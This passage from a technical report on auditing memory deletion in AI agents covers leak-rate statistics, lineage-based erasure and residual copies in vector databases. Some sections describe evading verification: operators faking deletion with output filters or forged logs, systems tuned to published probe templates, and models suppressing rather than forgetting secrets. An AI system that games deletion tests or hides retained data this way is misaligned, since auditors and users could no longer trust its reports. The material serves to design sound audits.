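Suppose f is 34%, s is 95% and the judge reports leaks in 40% of the agents whose memories were deleted. The estimated leak rate is (40 − 34)/(95 − 34), or about 10%. But with 30 agents in each group, the margin of error is roughly ±40 percentage points, so the estimate is too imprecise to be useful.

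A high rate among the twins matters less when the effect is large. In the provider test, Yao and colleagues subtracted the twins' rate of 32% and still found a large residue.

### What zero recoveries can prove

If an agent leaks with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no leaks in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

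p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a leak | Leak rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For small rates, the bound is close to 3/n. It is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which also covers counts above zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) uses this interval to bound the probability that a model's next reply leaks, and a related method to bound the probability that it leaks more than a given share of the secret. The second bound suits a gate code, since knowing three of its four digits is nearly as useful as knowing all four.

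Published bounds can differ for the same data. For 0 recoveries in 50, Saleh and colleagues give an upper limit of 7.1% because they use a two-sided interval, while the one-sided bound is 5.8%. The bootstrap, another common method, fails here because it estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, and resampling 50 zeros always gives zero.

The formula also assumes independent trials. If a surviving summary makes an assistant leak on most questions, ten answers from that assistant provide little more evidence than one. A tester who asks 30 assistants ten questions each and finds no leaks can then claim only that fewer than 9.5% of assistants leak under these questions. Treating the answers as 300 independent trials would wrongly give a bound of 1%. Xie and colleagues handle this by resampling whole dialogues instead of individual questions, so their 1,742 questions count as 50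 independent units.

Small samples also limit how bad a deletion a tester can demonstrate. In a membership test, *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* replaces the measured error rates with their upper bounds before calculating the smallest ε that fits the results:

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FP_high) / FN_high)

FP_high and FN_high are the upper bounds on the false positive and false negative rates. Suppose an examiner makes no mistakes on 30 agents with deleted memories and 30 twins. Both bounds are then 9.5%, so with δ = 0 the result shows only that ε is at least 2.3. No mistakes on 200 of each would show that ε is at least 4.2. Because this method gives only a lower limit on ε, it can show that a deletion failed but not that one succeeded.

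Individual users can rarely run so many trials. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020) suggests that a user with few samples should raise the test's estimated success rate after a real deletion and lower its estimated rate without one. This makes the two cases harder to distinguish, so the conclusion is safer if the user can still tell them apart.

### Comparing each agent with its own twin

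When each deleted-from agent has a twin with the same history, a tester should compare them pair by pair. These are invented results for 100 households:

| | Twin avoids Tarn | Twin books Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted-from assistant avoids Tarn | 34 | 10 |
| Deleted-from assistant books Tarn | 2 | 54 |

44 of the assistants avoid Tarn, compared with 36 of the twins. A test that treats them as two unrelated groups gives a p-value of about 0.25, so a gap this large would often arise by chance. McNemar's test uses only the 12 households where the assistant and its twin behaved differently. If the deletion had left no influence, each of those households would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would then have a probability of about 0.04.

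Yao and colleagues used McNemar's test for yes-or-no outcomes. For graded outcomes such as action distance, they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of each pair's difference. Pairing helps less when the model samples its words at random, because even identical agents then often behave differently.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a tester runs 20 households in each arm, and 9 assistants and 7 twins avoid Tarn. The difference is far from significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −20 to +40 percentage points, so the rule might have lost all its influence or kept a great deal of it. If a non-significant difference counts as a pass, an operator could pass the test by running fewer trials.

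Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that a meaningful difference exists unless the data rule it out. Before collecting data, the tester sets a margin, the largest acceptable difference. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below the negative margin. At the usual 5% level, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the negative margin and the margin.

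Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points and each arm has 400 households. If 38% of the assistants and 36% of the twins avoid Tarn, the 90% interval is about −3.6 to +7.6 points, and the deletion passes. With a margin of 5 points, the deletion would fail on the same data. The tester must choose the margin before seeing the interval, because anyone who has seen it can pick a margin that contains it.

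A stricter margin requires more households. If both arms avoid Tarn 36% of the time, an 80% chance of passing requires about 400 independent households per arm at a 10-point margin and about 1,600 at a 5-point margin. The margin should also depend on how much harm a remaining influence could do. Ten points may be tolerable for a courier preference, but for a gate code it would allow one assistant in ten to give the code away. Twins almost never produce a random string, so testing for one reduces to bounding the recovery rate when no recoveries are observed.

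No study described here ran an equivalence test on a deletion. Yao and colleagues leave for future work an equivalence test of their replayed agents with a margin registered in advance. Xie and colleagues call two of their systems tied because the overall scores differ by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 7.6. That interval also includes a gap of seven points, so "not distinguishable" would be more accurate than "tied".

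### Taking the worst of many probes

One disclosure is enough to lose a secret, so it makes sense to judge an agent by its worst reply. *Leak@k* (2025) does this for unlearned models, scoring each question by the most revealing of k sampled answers. But every extra attempt is also another chance of a false alarm. If each probe has a false alarm rate f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k probes is

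1 − (1 − f)^k

If each probe has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, a test with six independent probes will wrongly flag about 6% of clean agents. If a judge raises false alarms on 34% of probes, the same test will flag 92% of them. Exact searches for long random strings avoid this problem because a clean agent is unlikely to guess such a string, even in thousands of attempts.

The tester therefore has to give the twins the same probes as the agents, with the same number of attempts, and compare the worst replies from each. Yao and colleagues did this with their six probes. None of the 30 twins in each suite revealed a target, but the false alarm rate for the whole set of probes could still be as high as 9.5% in any one suite. Even that rate cannot explain why every agent that was only told to forget failed.

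Running a separate significance test for each probe can also make a successful deletion look like a failure. With 20 independent probes and a 5% threshold, a perfect deletion has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of probes, giving 0.25% each, but this makes real leaks harder to detect. It is usually better to choose one main outcome in advance, such as whether any probe reveals the target, and test it once.

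### Probes the developer has not seen

A developer who knows the questions can make an agent pass without deleting anything. The strategies in AfterDeleteBench all draw on seven question templates, and the attacks in BEMULA use five fixed formats that Xie and colleagues published. A filter could refuse prompts that use those templates and formats and still let the assistant write the gate code into a courier's delivery instructions.

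Publishing questions lets other researchers repeat a test, so a tester might release some and withhold others of the same kinds. If the system does much better on the published questions, the developer has probably tuned it to them, deliberately or not. Withheld questions can be used only once on a commercial service, because the provider can read them in its logs afterwards.

A deletion test can also recover less information when the records are unlike those used to design it. Saleh and colleagues chose an answer format for Mistral using practice users, then tried it on new ones. Mistral recovered 71.5% of the codes when the new users' records resembled the practice records, but only 49% when the wording and vocabulary were unfamiliar. The deletion procedure was the same in both cases, so the lower figure doesn't mean that deletion worked better.

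### Which results depend on the model

Most of the experiments used small or inexpensive models and invented secrets, and several used a single memory design:

| Study | Models | Memory | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saleh and colleagues | Three, with 7 to 14 billion parameters | One design built for the test | Invented codes |
| Yao and colleagues | Three, with 7 to 8 billion parameters | One design for a running session | Details from existing tasks, and preferences |
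| Zhang and colleagues | Four low-cost models | Five designs | 456 invented secrets |
| Xie and colleagues | Two low-cost models and one with 32 billion parameters | Six systems, plus the full conversation | Facts about 50 invented users |

Ohrimenko similarly evaluated DeLLM with GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5-nano. None of these experiments used the most capable models of late 2026.

The exact percentages are therefore poor predictors of results for other agents. In tests by Xie and colleagues, switching LangMem from GPT-5.6-Luna to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash raised its preservation rate from 20% to 74%. In Ramesh's tests, the gated memory passed its checks for six of eight records in a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, but for fewer records in both smaller and larger versions with the same settings.

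Failures to recover a secret are especially unlikely to carry over to stronger models. In AfterDeleteBench's main experiment, Qwen never assembled the split codes. It often succeeded in a separate experiment that supplied every part and the rule for joining them, and a stronger model might manage without that help. Stronger models may also write more complete notes. When Ameur and colleagues made only the deleted messages unreadable, the surviving notes revealed 22 of 35 secrets (or at least their topics) if a 1.5-billion-parameter model had written them. When a 7-billion-parameter model had written the notes, an attacker recovered 67 of 71. The two runs covered different amounts of conversation, so model size may not explain the whole difference. A stronger model might also be better at following an instruction to keep quiet, which would make suppression harder to detect.

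Other conclusions don't depend much on the model. Deleting a stored record cannot change the next answer in a running session if the prompt and the cache stay the same, whichever model reads them. The proof that replay is exact holds for any deterministic model. The finding that surviving evidence still implies a secret also has broad support across models. After the guided cleanup by Zhang and colleagues, residual recovery differed between models by at most about five percentage points in four of the memory designs and by about ten in the fifth.

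Tests that use invented secrets can also miss copies that real use would create, because real users repeat themselves, attach files and ask the agent to act on what they said. In their survey, Xu and colleagues note that the three most relevant agent studies did not check whether earlier tool calls had left the information to be deleted in files, messages or outside services.

### What tests on commercial products add

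Jarin and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on deployed agents. They gave their free accounts the invented people's details through either ordinary chats or pasted text with phrases such as "remember this". The table shows how often direct questions then revealed a detail. For the "memories kept" columns, they deleted the chats but not the saved memories.

| Product | Chats, memories kept | Chats, all deleted | Pasted text, memories kept | Pasted text, all deleted |
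|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

Replika revealed 13.4% of the details from chats and 17.8% of those from pasted text after full deletion.

Copilot's deletion control appears almost useless in one half of the table and almost perfect in the other. The test used only two invented people, so we can't tell whether the way the details arrived made the difference. Gemini's option for deleting saved memories was unavailable, so the researchers deleted the chats instead, as they had for the "memories kept" columns. Leakage still fell by 10 to 14 percentage points. The cause must have been something other than an extra deletion, such as a delay in processing the first one or random variation.

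Scoring errors matter most for the lowest rates. The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with human labels on 99% of 500 replies, so errors alone might explain Claude's 0.6%. They could not explain ChatGPT's 26.7%, but guessing might explain part of it, because the details included gender, country and relationship status. Testing accounts that had never been given the details would have measured the effect of guessing. Guessing is unlikely to explain some of the other details that ChatGPT still revealed, such as ulcerative colitis and the approval of an H-1B work visa. The study is therefore good evidence that deletion sometimes failed, but weaker evidence of how often it failed.

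Jarin and colleagues waited 48 hours after each deletion. Since OpenAI's policy allows up to 30 days to delete chats permanently, a second test after a month would show whether the leaks were temporary, though the products may have changed by then. Perplexity and Meta AI dropped long-term memory during the study, so the researchers had to leave them out.

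## What can the store's own records prove?

An assistant can pass every test of its behaviour while a file on the operator's server still contains a gate code that was meant to be deleted. Ameur and colleagues sent mem0 messages containing three secrets, searched for memories on those topics and deleted every match. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, so questions to the agent would probably have revealed nothing. But all three secrets were still in mem0's files, in its history table and in the database behind its vector store. In a longer run, mem0 deleted 20 memories on request, but its history file still held six secrets.

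An inspector who can open the files could find these copies by searching for the exact text, but would miss a profile entry that paraphrases the deleted message. The inspector needs the store's lineage records to find paraphrases.

### Recording what the model saw

Ameur and colleagues compare two rules for deciding which records count as parents of a new one. The attributed rule picks the likely parents, which in their tests were the three records in the prompt whose embeddings were closest to the new record's. The sound rule counts every record that was in the prompt when the model wrote the new one.

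Nobody can tell from outside which parts of a prompt the model used, so the sound rule relies only on a log of the prompts. This can make the rule seem excessive. For example, if the household assistant reads Monday's message while noting a dentist's appointment, the message becomes a parent of the dentist note even if the model didn't use it.

Its justification is the context confinement lemma. Let s be a source record and Cl(s) its closure, meaning s and everything derived from it, directly or through other records. The model writes each derived record d as a function of its context, its weights θ and its random numbers ω:

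d = W(context, θ, ω)

If the source records are statistically independent and the software follows the sound rule, then by the lemma the contents of all records outside Cl(s) depend only on θ, ω and the other sources, and so carry no information about s.

The proof is by induction on the order in which records entered the store. A source other than s is independent of s by assumption. A derived record outside Cl(s) has no parent in Cl(s), since otherwise it would be in the closure too. Its context contained only earlier records that do not depend on s, so the new record does not depend on s either. Deleting the closure therefore removes every record that s could have influenced, including paraphrases that no search would match.

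Ameur and colleagues give three limits that no storage scheme can remove. The model's weights may already hold the information. Other sources may contain it, for instance if the user repeated the gate code on Thursday. Someone may also have copied it out of the system before the deletion request.

The independence assumption is hard to meet for an assistant that talks to people and uses tools. Suppose the assistant writes the code into a calendar invitation and reads the invitation back a week later. The software would normally store the result as a new source with no parents, although it came from Monday's message. An inspector should therefore check whether the lineage still links information to its original source after it leaves through a tool and returns.

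The lemma also covers only the records that exist. Suppose the store once held the note "User likes Tarn", and the assistant overwrote it after reading Monday's message. Deleting the closure removes the new version but does not restore the old one, which a never-exposed twin would still have. With sound lineage, we can therefore show that no surviving record carries the target's content, but not that the agent matches its twin. Replaying the history without the target would restore the missing note.

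### Keys that follow the lineage

Even a complete list of descendants does not help with copies in backups and deleted database rows, which the operator may be unable to overwrite. LinEra, the system built by Ameur and colleagues, handles these by encrypting every record under a key that depends on its parents' keys:

source record: k = F(S, t)

derived record: k = H(k₁, …, k_m, F(S, t))

S is a secret held by the store, t is the record's random tag, k₁ to k_m are the parents' keys, and F and H are functions that produce new keys. To forget Monday's message, the software replaces S with a "punctured" version that can be used to compute F for every tag except that message's. Someone with only the new secret can't recompute the message's key, or the keys that depend on it for the summary and the profile entry written from the summary, so the software does not have to find any of the copies.

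To test this, the researchers planted secrets in long conversations, had a model write the memories, and deleted the messages containing the secrets. They then acted as an attacker with every file and the current keys, and looked for each secret in the readable records, the raw bytes of the files and the embeddings. They also checked whether notes written from the deleted messages still revealed the secret's topic.

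| How the software deleted | Small model's notes: recovered of 35 | Larger model's notes: recovered of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 70 |
| Destroying the deleted message's own key | 22 | 67 |
| LinEra with the attributed rule | 3 | 13 |
| LinEra with the sound rule | 0 | 0 |

Some of these recoveries revealed only the secret's topic, which is all the attributed rule leaked. The zeros in the last row follow from the design if the software recorded every parent and destroyed the old secret. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the software works as the proof assumes.

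### How much the sound rule erases

A derived record survives only if the user deletes none of the source messages behind it. If a record draws on f messages, directly or through earlier notes, and the user deletes each message with probability p, the record survives with probability

(1 − p)^f

With f = 4 and p = 1%, this is 0.99⁴, or about 96%, so the deletion erases about 4% of such records. With f = 100, it erases 63%.

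Each summary of a whole session drew on an average of 182 messages, because the model also read earlier summaries while writing it. Each note written from a window of four messages drew on an average of 3.8. The table shows the results after the researchers deleted a random 1% of messages. The score measures how many words the agent's answers share with the correct ones, and it covers only questions whose evidence remained after the deletion.

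| What the model read when writing | Derived records erased | Score before deletion | Score after deletion | Score after rewriting lost notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions and earlier summaries | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Four-message windows | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

Sound deletion therefore loses much less when windows are short, and rewriting the lost notes from the surviving messages recovers the rest. But the model also copies more faithfully from short windows. The exact secret reached a derived record in 68 of 71 cases with short windows and 60 with whole sessions, so deleting derived records matters even more in a store that uses short windows.

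Adding the sound rule to existing software can make it lose most of its memories when messages are forgotten. Mem0, for example, shows its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts. With the rule added, forgetting the messages that held secrets left 3 of 130 memories in the longer test run. Real deletions may do less damage than random ones, since deleting several messages from one conversation affects fewer memories than deleting the same number scattered over a year.

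### Lineage without encryption

Ohrimenko's DeLLM uses the same rule for conversations. It stores the links between messages and replies in a provenance graph and keeps the graph sparse by putting at most five past messages into each prompt.

In a test with 100 invented people, GPT-4.1-nano correctly answered every question about the facts chosen for deletion while they were still in memory. After the deletion it answered 2.5% of them correctly, compared with 1% for a model with no memory, and it still answered every question about the other facts. Deleting by similarity of meaning worked less well. In a test on 20 of the people, a search broad enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate removed so many other messages that accuracy on the remaining facts fell to 25.8%.

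The graph does not link messages that the user wrote, even when they reveal much the same information, as "I usually run next to the Seine" and "I live in Paris" do. Software also has to record lineage as text is written. On a set of existing conversations with no record of what each prompt had contained, DeLLM could delete only the messages that matched the request. Many operators may have the same problem, since a pilot test by Ding and colleagues found that current memory software does not expose some of the information needed to govern stored records.

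DeLLM's definition of deletion also allows the software to mark a message as unavailable while leaving its text on the disk. A correct provenance graph can then show that the message will stay out of future prompts, but not that the software has erased the text.

### Deleted vectors that stay on disk

Vector databases often delete in this way. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored embeddings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles and deleted 500 of them. ChromaDB's normal interface returned nothing for the deleted entries, but the researchers extracted all 500 vectors from its index file, practically unchanged. The FAISS index they tested has no delete function. The evidence for Weaviate is indirect, since it comes from its files growing from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion.

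Software can often reconstruct some of the original text from an embedding. One program, Vec2Text, guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding and keeps correcting the guess to bring its embedding closer to the original one. In a test on 1,000 synthetic patient records, it recovered 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses, but no dates of birth or record numbers. On real intensive-care notes, it recovered almost nothing without extra training.

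An attacker who can guess the wording of the message might still recover a gate code from a deleted vector by computing embeddings for all 10,000 versions of the sentence and picking the closest. Ameur and colleagues tried this with 100 candidates per secret and identified 26 of 35 secrets from deleted vectors.

Deleted vectors that stay in the index may also affect live searches through their old links. Chakraborttii and colleagues compared an index that still contained 50 deleted vectors with one from which they had been fully removed, and 95% of the result lists differed. This is closer to the comparison that *Ghost Echoes* lacked, but the lists could differ even if the old links had no effect. The queries were all close to deleted vectors, and a search that finds ten results and then hides a deleted one returns only nine.

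Their remedy is to encrypt a user's deleted vectors and destroy the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and reduced recovery of personal details to zero. This does not protect a copy made before the encryption. LinEra encrypts records from the start, so even an old backup of its files is unreadable unless it also includes the old secret S. An inspector therefore has to find out where the keys have been stored. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common database, left key material recoverable from free pages, and they recommend keeping keys in separate hardware.

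### When the operator may be dishonest

All of this assumes that the inspector sees the real store, but the operator could keep a secret copy elsewhere and have the agent behave as if the memories were gone.

Research on model weights shows how little outside tests can do about this. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) faked deletions in image classifiers. For requests to delete individual images, they left the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it. If the filter recognised a "deleted" image, it returned the model's prediction for a similar image outside the training data. Three tests based on the model's outputs accepted 97.7% of these fakes. An agent's operator could likewise install a filter that removes 6192 from replies.

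A test that compared the model's internal representations before and after the supposed deletion rejected 99.8% of the same fakes, as expected, because the fakes left those representations unchanged. The test also assumes that the representations come from the model the provider submitted. Inspecting a memory store has a similar weakness, because an operator could show the inspector a clean database and run the agent on another.

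Logs can also be unreliable. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider that must log every retraining step so that a verifier can repeat the process and confirm that no deleted image appears. The paper's dishonest provider obeyed this rule but chose remaining images that would change the model in nearly the same way as the deleted ones. Its log was valid, and the provider also passed a test with planted images meant to reveal whether the model had trained on them.

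However, the attack may have kept little of the deleted information. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the model produced by the attack scored at most 83.8 out of 100 on the deleted images, compared with 83.6 after honest retraining and 100 before deletion. A second attack, which forged the log from the original training records, kept the score at 100 but failed the test with planted images. The study shows that a valid log can hide dishonest choices, but neither attack both passed every check and clearly kept the deleted information.

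An agent's operator would have less freedom to choose the messages and their order, because a conversation's order is fixed and the user knows what they wrote. If the model is deterministic, an inspector could replay the user's messages without the target and compare the result with the store.

Later methods are designed to make such records harder to forge. In *zkUnlearner* (2025), the provider first commits to a model, so that it cannot substitute another later. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that it carried out the unlearning correctly, without revealing the data or the model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, also describes processors that protect a computation from the operator's interference, but considers the amount of computation both approaches require a significant obstacle. Even a perfect proof covers only the data that the provider committed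 to, not a copy made before the process began.

### Receipts, logs and destroyed keys

Operators can offer several kinds of evidence for a deletion:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | The operator stated that it deleted something at a given time | The statement is false or omits derived records |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has altered the entries since an outsider last recorded the log's state | The operator never logged some copies |
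| Proof of computation | The stated procedure ran correctly on the committed data | Other data exists outside the commitment |
| Destroyed key | Nobody can read anything encrypted under that key | A copy of the key or of the unencrypted text survives |

The signed proof that Chakraborttii and colleagues generate is a receipt in this sense. It covers the user's identifier, the old and new key periods and the time, so it shows that the operator signed a record of the key change, but it can't show that the operator erased every copy of the old key. A receipt is still useful, because a user who later finds the data can prove that the operator claimed to have deleted it.

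Tamper-evident logs often use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint of the previous one. Changing an old entry changes all the later fingerprints. Someone outside the company must hold a recent fingerprint, or the company could rewrite the whole chain undetected. The log also mustn't preserve the deleted content. Anyone could recover a four-digit gate code from its plain fingerprint by computing the fingerprints of all 10,000 possibilities, so it is safer to identify records by random numbers.

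Ameur and colleagues argue that destroying keys supports a stronger claim than a receipt does, because the operator can show that no key exists anywhere that decrypts the message or its derivatives. That claim goes further than their security proof, which assumes that the attacker never saw the secret S before the deletion. The operator had S before the deletion and could have copied it. The claim is much more credible if S has never left a hardware module that the operator cannot read.

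### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Claim about the deleted message | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| No record in the store was written from it | Inspection |
| Backups and deleted rows no longer reveal it | Inspection |
| The assistant does not give the gate code when asked | Behaviour |
| The model's weights do not supply the code | Behaviour |
| The courier rule no longer affects bookings | Both |
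| Nobody could work out the code from what remains | Both |

Behavioural tests cannot support the first two claims, because the agent may not read a record for months and backups don't enter its prompts. Checking the weights does require a behavioural test, because an inspector can't look up a gate code among billions of numbers. The inspector has to question the model with the memory store switched off, but can check training logs to see whether the provider used the user's chats at all.

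A complete lineage includes surviving records derived from the courier rule that no tester would have thought to probe. Comparing the agent's bookings with those of twin agents that never saw the rule can detect what lineage misses, such as an overwritten note or a rule that returned through the calendar. For inference, *MemCut* already combines inspection with behavioural testing in its residual recovery test.
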